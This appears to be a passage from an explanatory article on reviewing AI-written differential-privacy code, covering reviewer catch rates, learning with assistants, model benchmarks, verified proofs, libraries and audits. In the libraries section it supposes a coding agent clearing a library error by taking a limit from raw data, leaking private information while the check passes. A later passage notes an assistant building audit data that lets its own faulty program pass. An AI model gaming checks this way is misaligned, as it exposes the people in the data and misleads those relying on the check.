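No published experiment seems to vary how often AI-generated code is wrong and measure how many errors reviewers catch. The closest recent work is *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (Epping, Caplin and colleagues, 2026), which is about people who label images of blood cells to train AI. When 10% of the cells were cancerous, students missed 51% of the cancerous ones, even though the researchers had told them the proportion.

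### An illustrative calculation

Suppose a reviewer checks 100 programs, catches 67% of the flawed ones and wrongly rejects 26% of the correct ones. This reviewer is hypothetical, because the first rate comes from the trained privacy students and the second from the programmers who judged assertions. The first two columns below show the results if 50 of the programs are flawed and if two are.

In the third column, rarity also lowers the catch rate, from 67% to 33%. This doubles the share of flawed programs that the reviewer misses, a smaller increase than in the mammography study. In the standard model of such decisions, a reviewer who catches 67% of flawed programs and rejects 26% of correct ones finds the flawed programs more suspicious by 1.08 standard deviations on average. If that difference stays the same and the reviewer has only become more reluctant to object, false rejections also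 fall, to about 6% of correct programs.

| Out of 100 programs | 50 flawed, 67% caught | 2 flawed, 67% caught | 2 flawed, 33% caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flawed programs caught | 33.5 | 1.3 | 0.7 |
| Flawed programs approved | 16.5 | 0.7 | 1.3 |
| Correct programs rejected | 13 | 25 | 6 |
| Flawed share of approved programs | 31% | 0.9% | 1.4% |

Better programs help more here than better reviewing does. In the second and third cases, even a reviewer who approved everything would let through only two flawed programs out of 100. But the share of the reviewer's objections that are justified falls from about seven in ten with 50 flawed programs to one in twenty with two, which gives the reviewer a good reason to object less often.

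The number of flawed programs that get past review also depends on how many programs people write. If code becomes easier to produce and a company writes 2,500 programs instead of 100, a 2% flaw rate again gives 50 flawed programs. At the lower catch rate, 33.5 of them get through on average, twice as many as when half of 100 programs were flawed and the reviewer was alert.

### Planted errors and extra reviewers

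Planting errors among the real work is one way to keep reviewers alert. In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) had students search for a letter T that was present in 10% of displays. Students found more of the Ts in the original displays when the researchers mixed in extra displays that contained a T and revealed it after each answer. Airport security similarly projects fake weapons into the X-ray images of travellers' bags.

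A company could plant flawed programs in its review queue in the same way, as long as it removed them before anyone used them. The flaws would need to vary, because in a second experiment with two different targets, the benefit for each target depended on how often that target had been planted. Planting a wrong `sensitivity = 1` might therefore do little to help reviewers notice when a program exceeds its privacy budget. A game described in the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* also suggests that rarity matters separately for each kind of target. Players spotted 92% of the illegal items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time.

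Becker and colleagues list several other remedies that failed in earlier studies, including making people wait before they answered and showing them which parts of the image they had not looked at. Setting a minimum time for each code review could also fail.

Extra reviewers don't always help. When Epping and colleagues combined seven students' answers by majority vote, the group missed more of the rare cancerous cells than a typical individual did, because a majority vote usually misses what most individuals miss. A company could instead investigate every program that any reviewer objects to. In the illustration, three independent reviewers who each catch 33% of flawed programs would together catch 70%, while wrongly rejecting about 18% of correct ones. The gain would be smaller if the reviewers had learned from the same five examples, because they would tend to miss the same mistakes.

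### Learning with an assistant

Checking requires knowledge of the subject, and many people now learn a subject while an assistant does part of the work. Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, tested what programmers learn this way. They recruited 52 people who used Python at least once a week but had never used Trio, a library for running several tasks at once. Everyone had up to 35 minutes to write two short programs with Trio. A randomly chosen half had an assistant based on GPT-4o, which could write both programs in full. Everyone then took a quiz on Trio without AI.

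The group with the assistant averaged 50% on the quiz and the other group 67%, according to a summary by Anthropic, the AI company behind the research. The paper gives a gap of 4.15 points out of 27, which is about 15 percentage points rather than 17. The assistant did not make people reliably faster. The gap in scores was largest on questions about finding bugs, although the researchers had not planned that comparison.

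Shen and Tamkin then watched the screen recordings and sorted people by how they had used the assistant.

| Use of the assistant | People | Average quiz score | Average minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Got code from it, then asked questions to understand the code | 2 | 86% | 24 |
| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 68% | 24 |
| Asked only about concepts and fixed their own errors | 7 | 65% | 22 |
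| Had it write all the code | 4 | 39% | 19.5 |
| Started with questions, then had it write the code | 4 | 35% | 22 |
| Had it repeatedly debug or check their code | 4 | 24% | 31 |

Weighted by group size, the first three groups average 69%, about the same as people without an assistant, and the last three average 33%. People who left the checking to the assistant scored lowest. But people chose how to use the assistant, so those who asked for explanations may have been more curious or more able to begin with, and those who left the checking to it may have done so because they were already struggling. The groups are also very small.

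Research on other skills has found similar patterns. In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), people solved logic puzzles alone, then with AI help available on request, then alone again. Those who had asked for help did worse once it was gone. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) followed 10,419 users of Codeforces, a competitive programming site. Users with stronger signs of AI use in their practice records improved more slowly, except among those linked to the rosters of two elite competitions. In both studies, the people who relied on AI may have differed from the others in ways that also affected their progress.

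The Trio result may not carry over fully to private analysis code. Shen and Tamkin think the group without AI learned more because its members ran into more errors and had to fix them. A novice who writes a private analysis by hand in ordinary Python gets no error message for a wrong sensitivity, so removing the assistant would not by itself teach them what sensitivity is. A library such as OpenDP, which stops when the programmer leaves out the limits on the data, would produce some of the missing errors.

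Asking about concepts may not be enough either. One of the six novices in the first privacy study asked ChatGPT the right question about sensitivity and still submitted a program that broke its privacy guarantee. People learning Trio, by contrast, could run their code to check whether they had understood the answer.

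## Can models and software tools do the checking instead?

Many people lack the knowledge and attention that checking takes, but the model may not be a reliable substitute. When Chu and colleagues had GPT-4o check its own 15 programs against a list of the five types of mistake, with code examples, it repaired only the five that calculated averages. In two of the other ten, it replaced the original mistake with a different one.

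| Mistake | Programs with it before the self-check | After |
|---|---|---|
| Misused sensitivity | 5 | 3 |
| Unprivatized data-dependent settings | 3 | 1 |
| Partial privatization | 3 | 0 |
| Excess noise | 2 | 0 |
| Exceeded budget | 8 | 9 |

When the model checked its own code, it fixed none of the exceeded privacy budgets and introduced another. All of these mistakes were in the two harder analyses, so it is unclear from this test whether the model failed because of the type of mistake or the complexity of the program. Trained students also found exceeded budgets the hardest mistake to spot, so a novice who reviewed the code after the model would probably miss them too.

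### Judging privacy claims

Later models are much better at this kind of reasoning. DPrivBench, the test set that Wang and colleagues released in April 2026, has 713 questions that each describe an algorithm and ask whether it satisfies a stated guarantee. The 588 textbook questions combine 49 functions with six standard ways of adding noise, and each combination appears once with enough noise and once with too little. One function adds up how far each of n values between 0 and 1 lies from their average. Changing one value also moves the average, which changes the other distances, so finding the sensitivity takes some work. It is 2(n − 1)/n, which is almost 2 for large n.

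GPT-5 at its highest reasoning setting answered 99.5% of the textbook questions correctly. The other ten models scored between 57% and 92%, where guessing would give 50%. Many of them made mistakes on report noisy max, a method that adds noise to every candidate's score and publishes only the name of the candidate with the highest noisy score. In these questions the method needs noise of scale 2Δ/ε, but the models often accepted Δ/ε, which is the correct scale for publishing a single number. Worked examples help models as well as people. After seeing one solved question, GPT-5 at its lowest setting improved from 57% to 74%.

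The other 125 questions come from research papers. Wang and colleagues turned true claims into false ones by changing a step of the algorithm, dropping an assumption or overstating the guarantee. GPT-5.5 at its high setting did best, answering 88% correctly. Answering "no" every time would score 66%, because 83 of the claims are false. The reported precision and recall imply that GPT-5.5 accepted eight or nine of those 83 false claims and rejected about six of the 42 true ones.

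A right answer can come with a wrong argument, which matters to a novice who hopes to learn from the explanation. Wang and colleagues had GPT-5.4 grade the reasoning behind the correct answers to the research questions. It judged the argument sound in 98% of them for GPT-5.5 but in only 43% for Gemini 2.5 Flash, an older Google model. (The grader and the best-graded model come from the same family, so the 98% may be generous.)

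The scores could understate or overstate how well a model would check a novice's program. The researchers switched off all tools, so the models could not look up a theorem or run a calculation. Supplying the relevant theorem clearly improved the results on the 18 hardest research questions. But the questions were in words and formulas, with the assumptions spelled out. Someone checking a Python script first has to work out which algorithm it carries out and whether it clips the data before or after counting it.

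### Groups that partly overlap

Question 106 describes a dataset split into groups X₁, X₂, X₃ and so on, with a separate private analysis run on each. No group shares anyone with the next one in the list, and the question is whether the whole set of results is as private as its least private part. Parallel composition would guarantee this if no two groups shared anyone, but here X₁ and X₃ may overlap. Suppose a restaurant publishes a customer count for each day from Monday to Sunday, and no customer comes on two consecutive days. One customer could still come on Monday, Wednesday, Friday and Sunday. If each count has a privacy loss of 1, that customer's total privacy loss is 4.

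Gemini 3.1 Pro answered this question correctly in one of five attempts, and every other model, including GPT-5.5, was wrong every time. Several trained students had misapplied the same rule by assuming that separate products meant separate users. The models, by contrast, were given the condition in symbols but treated it as the stronger, more familiar one.

The models' error is partly excusable because the question later calls the groups a "partition", which in mathematics normally means that no two of them overlap. Relying on that word could lead a model to answer yes.

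The answer key also looks wrong on another hard question, number 76. The algorithm estimates an average by adding up clipped values but leaves out the last one, and Wang and colleagues say this doubles the sensitivity. For a list a, b, c, d, the algorithm computes a + b + c. Removing b gives a + c, and removing d gives a + b. In both cases the sum changes by one value, as it would if the algorithm included every value. The change can be larger only if removing a record also reorders the others. Unless the question is meant to allow reordering, the noise is sufficient, and the models that answered yes were right. One question hardly affects the overall scores, but a novice would have had no way to tell whether those models or the key was right.

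### Newer models and machine-checked proofs

Nobody seems to have published DPrivBench scores for the strongest models of late 2026, such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra or Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2. The April scores are not the limit of what models can do, because GPT-6 Astra has since solved a well-known open problem in differential privacy.

In this problem, a program receives a stream of n zeros and ones and publishes a noisy running total after every step, so one person's entry affects all the later totals. The standard method, which dates from 2010, has an error that grows as the square of log n under pure differential privacy. For a million steps, ignoring constants, that is about 190. Until 2026 nobody had ruled out a method with an error of about log n, or 14. *Tight Lower Bounds for Differentially Private Continual Counting* (Harrison and Leeman, 2026) presents a proof that no method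 can improve on the standard one by more than a constant factor. Bairaktari, Dahl and Larsen proved the pure case at about the same time by a different argument.

*On GPT Astra's Proof of Lower Bound on Differentially Private Continual Counting* (Upadhyay, 2026) attributes the first of these proofs to GPT-6 Astra. The proof starts with a random stream and a copy with a short, randomly chosen block flipped. If the published totals were too accurate, an attacker could locate the block more often than the privacy guarantee allows. This is a far more advanced use of the same comparison of neighbouring datasets that shows `sensitivity = 1` to be wrong.

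A model that can do this has the knowledge to check a restaurant's statistics, but no published test measures whether it would catch nearly every mistake in ordinary scripts. The proof also needed expert readers. The first preprint stated several central claims without proof, and Upadhyay supplied the arguments for them, which a novice could not have done.

A computer-checked proof avoids that difficulty. *Pure-DP Statistical Query Release at the Conjectured Square-Root Rate* (Fitzsimons, 2026) proves how accurately many questions about the same dataset can be answered under pure differential privacy. Both the privacy and the accuracy were checked in Lean, a language in which a computer verifies every step, and two AI tools helped write the Lean version. But the method may have to search an exponentially large set of possible databases, so the proof has no practical program to accompany it.

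*Polynomial-Time Differentially Private Synthetic Graph Release with Nearly-Linear Additive Error* (Eliáš, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to something a computer can run. Its algorithm turns a private network, such as a record of who knows whom, into an artificial one with similar connections between any group and the rest. A single Lean theorem covers the algorithm's privacy, accuracy and running time. The theorem assumes a computer that calculates with exact numbers and draws exact noise. Real computers round both, and rounding can break a privacy guarantee. The theorem also doesn't rule out mistakes a programmer might make when turning the algorithm into code.

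Other checkers work on the code itself. *Theory Under Construction* (2026), a paper on writing research software with language models, describes one such tool, dp-verify-repair, which compares a program with six versions of the privacy definition and, if it finds a violation, constructs the smallest change that fixes it. Older checkers of this kind require people to write the program in a special language. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Efficient, End-to-End, and Tight DP Auditing* adds that they struggle with complicated algorithms and assume the basic noise functions are correct.

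### Libraries that track sensitivity

Privacy libraries such as OpenDP and Tumult Analytics prevent many mistakes by limiting what a programmer can do. They offer operations that specialists have examined, and track how much one person can affect each result. If a program keeps at most five visits per customer and then counts them, the library can calculate that the count has a sensitivity of 5 and add noise to match. A programmer who forgets the limit gets an error message instead of a plausible number.

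Cebere and colleagues recommend these two libraries wherever a project can accommodate them. Their audit found no violations in the two OpenDP algorithms it covered. It did not cover Tumult Analytics, because their method can't yet handle software that runs on several machines. They note that moving an existing data system to such a library can mean rewriting much of the system. Wang and colleagues similarly think that models can help with design and a first check, but that libraries remain essential for anything people actually use.

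A library protects only the steps that go through it. The participants who totalled the data with Pandas before passing it to Diffprivlib broke the privacy guarantee and got no warning. A library also cannot detect where a number came from, so it treats a limit copied from the raw data the same as one from public tax tables.

Chu and colleagues left libraries out of their tests, but coding agents that can run a program, read the error and try again may now handle them better. An OpenDP error about a missing limit would at least show that something is wrong. The agent might then take the limit from the raw data, which would clear the error but make the program leak private information. Nobody seems to have tested how often agents do this.

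### Forms that write the code

A guided interface asks for the settings in a form and then writes the program. One example is DP Wizard, from the OpenDP project, which produces a Python notebook that the user can run and edit. In *Can Graphical Tools Help Analysts Implement Differential Privacy?*, Dibia, Lu and colleagues tested it on 18 people, 12 of whom were not privacy experts. Participants used the form to publish the average and median time that visitors spent in a restaurant each day. The researchers fixed the privacy budget at ε = 1 and let participants choose the other settings. Participants then had to edit the notebook, first to halve ε and then to publish the total time instead.

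| What participants did | Number out of 18 |
|---|---|
| Completed the analyses | 18 |
| Chose the right columns and calculations | 18 |
| Thought about ε | 18 |
| Felt confident about editing the code | 14 |
| Thought about limits on the values | 12 |
| Set the limit on each person's contributions correctly | 5 |
| Could tell whether their edited analysis was correct | 4 |
| Thought about the effect of several releases | 2 |

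With the form, everyone finished their tasks with working code that runs on OpenDP. In the earlier comparison of four libraries, none of the six people who used OpenDP directly finished similar tasks about total and average time.

Dibia and colleagues conclude that all participants completed the tasks correctly, but only five set the contribution limit correctly. That limit determines the noise. If a visitor came five times, the user entered a limit of 1, and nothing removed the extra visits, the visitor's privacy loss could be five times the figure on the form. A form can require people to enter a limit, but these participants needed help choosing one. Fifteen found guidance on default settings missing, and ten found explanations of the settings missing.

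### Testing the finished program

Auditing lets people write the program as they like and then tests it. In the usual kind of audit, a tester runs the program many times on two neighbouring datasets and checks whether the outputs are easier to tell apart than ε allows. Early versions needed millions of runs. Newer ones can work with a single run, but *The Hitchhiker's Guide* reports that for complicated algorithms they detect much less leakage than the theory permits, so they miss many bugs. If a program fails the test, the result doesn't show which part is at fault.

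In February 2026 Cebere and colleagues introduced a method that looks inside the program and often needs only two runs. They used it to find bugs, including one in SmartNoise, an open-source privacy library. The bug is in a function that publishes a covariance, a measure of how two quantities vary together. The function clips the data and stores the result as `newdata`, but then calculates the covariance from `data`, the original. The noise is therefore right for clipped values that the program never uses.

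To catch this, the audit might test a covariance function on 100 records, each with two values that clipping should keep between 0 and 10. With clipping, replacing one record can change the covariance by at most 0.99, so the function declares that as its sensitivity. The tester prepares one dataset in which every record is (5, 5) and another that is identical except that one record is (1000, 1000).

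In the first run, the audit records the input, the declared sensitivity and the noisy output each time the program calls a noise function. Here the input is 0, because the records don't vary. The second run uses the other dataset, but the noise function returns the stored output from the first run, regardless of its input. Everything the program does with that output should therefore be the same as before. If the program takes a different path or uses a different noise scale, private data has reached a part of the code that should not depend on it.

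The audit then compares the inputs to the noise function in the two runs. Correct clipping would have changed the unusual record to (10, 10) and made the covariance about 0.25, well within the declared limit of 0.99, but without clipping the covariance is about 9,800. The audit reports a sensitivity violation at that call, and the developer only has to find out why the input was so large.

The programmer who introduced this bug knew that privacy required clipping the data and wrote code to do it, but then used the wrong variable name. Clipping can also fail when the code is right. Many languages store an invalid number as a special value called NaN, and a comparison such as "is this above the limit?" usually comes out false for it, so the value passes through unclipped. Of the libraries that Cebere and colleagues tested with NaN values, only Google's handled them correctly every time.

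The method would catch several of the mistakes in the program that publishes events per product, if the tester chose the right data. Adding a user with 200 events in one product would expose a mistake, because that product's total would change by 200 when the declared sensitivity is 1, but adding a user with a single event would not. The exact count of users is harder to catch because it never enters a noise function. The tester would have to mark it as a value that should stay the same in both runs, and would know to do that only if they already suspected the mistake.

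Audits can also point to code that sacrifices accuracy unnecessarily. In another part of SmartNoise, a formula for adding up privacy losses used 1/δ instead of the logarithm of 1/δ. As a result, the program fell back on a cruder formula and reported a larger total privacy loss than necessary, but this did not harm anyone's privacy. The audit revealed the discrepancy because its own estimate of the loss was much lower.

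Passing this audit does not prove that a program is private. Cebere and colleagues found 13 violations in expert-written libraries, but that is a minimum because they stopped at the first bug in each algorithm. An assistant could write the audit for a novice, since it takes only a few lines. But an assistant that wrongly assumes one event per user may well create test data with one event per user, and its faulty program would then pass.

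### What a person has to supply

A model or a tool can check a program only against the claim it is given. For example, GPT-4o mistakenly wrote the line `sensitivity = 7 / len(clipped_counts)`. This is wrong when neighbouring datasets differ by one added or removed user, because the number of users is then private. Some systems instead define neighbours as datasets of the same size in which one user's data has been replaced. The number of users is then public, and the line is fine because one user can change the average by less than 7/n. A novice who asks whether the code "satisfies differential privacy" could therefore get a correct yes for a definition they did not intend.

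The privacy unit raises the same difficulty. The theorem of Eliáš and colleagues guarantees privacy for a single connection in a network. If every connection has a weight of 1, a person with 200 of them could face a privacy loss of 200 times ε. The computer-checked proof is correct, but using it to promise protection for whole people would be misleading. Even a program that protects each user ID protects a person only if nobody has two accounts, and only someone who knows how the company assigns IDs can tell whether that is true.

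Whether groups share people also depends partly on facts that aren't in the data. Software could search for users who appear under two products, but finding none would not be enough to show that the groups are separate, since the guarantee has to hold for every dataset that could have existed. Knowing that the company sells each customer only one product would be enough. The auditing method of Cebere and colleagues has no access to such facts, so it can't determine whether two releases use different people. It adds up the releases' budgets as if they used the same people, which overstates the privacy loss for groups that really are separate.

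Choosing the privacy budget means deciding how much risk to accept on behalf of the people in the data. ChatGPT gave the novices little help with this choice. A better model could explain how each value would affect an attacker's chances of success and the accuracy of the statistics, but someone answerable to those people still has to choose.

### Do lists of mistakes go out of date?

The five mistakes in the privacy training came from a model that is more than two years old. Chu and colleagues argue that newer models will still make mistakes, though the common ones will differ, and that teachers can keep updating the examples.

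The five types of mistake will probably stay relevant, because they follow from the definition of differential privacy and the researchers found no sixth type when GPT-4o revised its programs. How often each mistake occurs changes faster. The training includes one practice program for each type, although GPT-4o exceeded the privacy budget four times as often as it added excess noise, and a newer model may make neither mistake.

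Updating the examples also takes more work as models improve. If a newer model made one mistake in every 50 programs, researchers would have to read about 1,050 programs to find as many mistakes as GPT-4o made in 15 programs. Automated audits could do some of that searching, but only for the kinds of fault they can detect.

The mistakes that remain may also be harder to teach students to spot. A beginner can learn in ten minutes that a count needs noise, but Question 106 involves a familiar rule with one condition weakened, and a reader has to know the rule precisely to notice the change. Still, a practice program in which some groups share people and others don't would fill a gap in the current training, and might have helped the nine students who didn't notice that the budget was exceeded.

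The seven questions in the training should need less updating than the examples, because they are about the program and its data and don't depend on which model wrote the code. The questions could also be given to the model. GPT-4o could not repair its harder programs when given the five mistakes, but a current model might. Repeating the self-check would take 15 short chats and an expert to mark the results.
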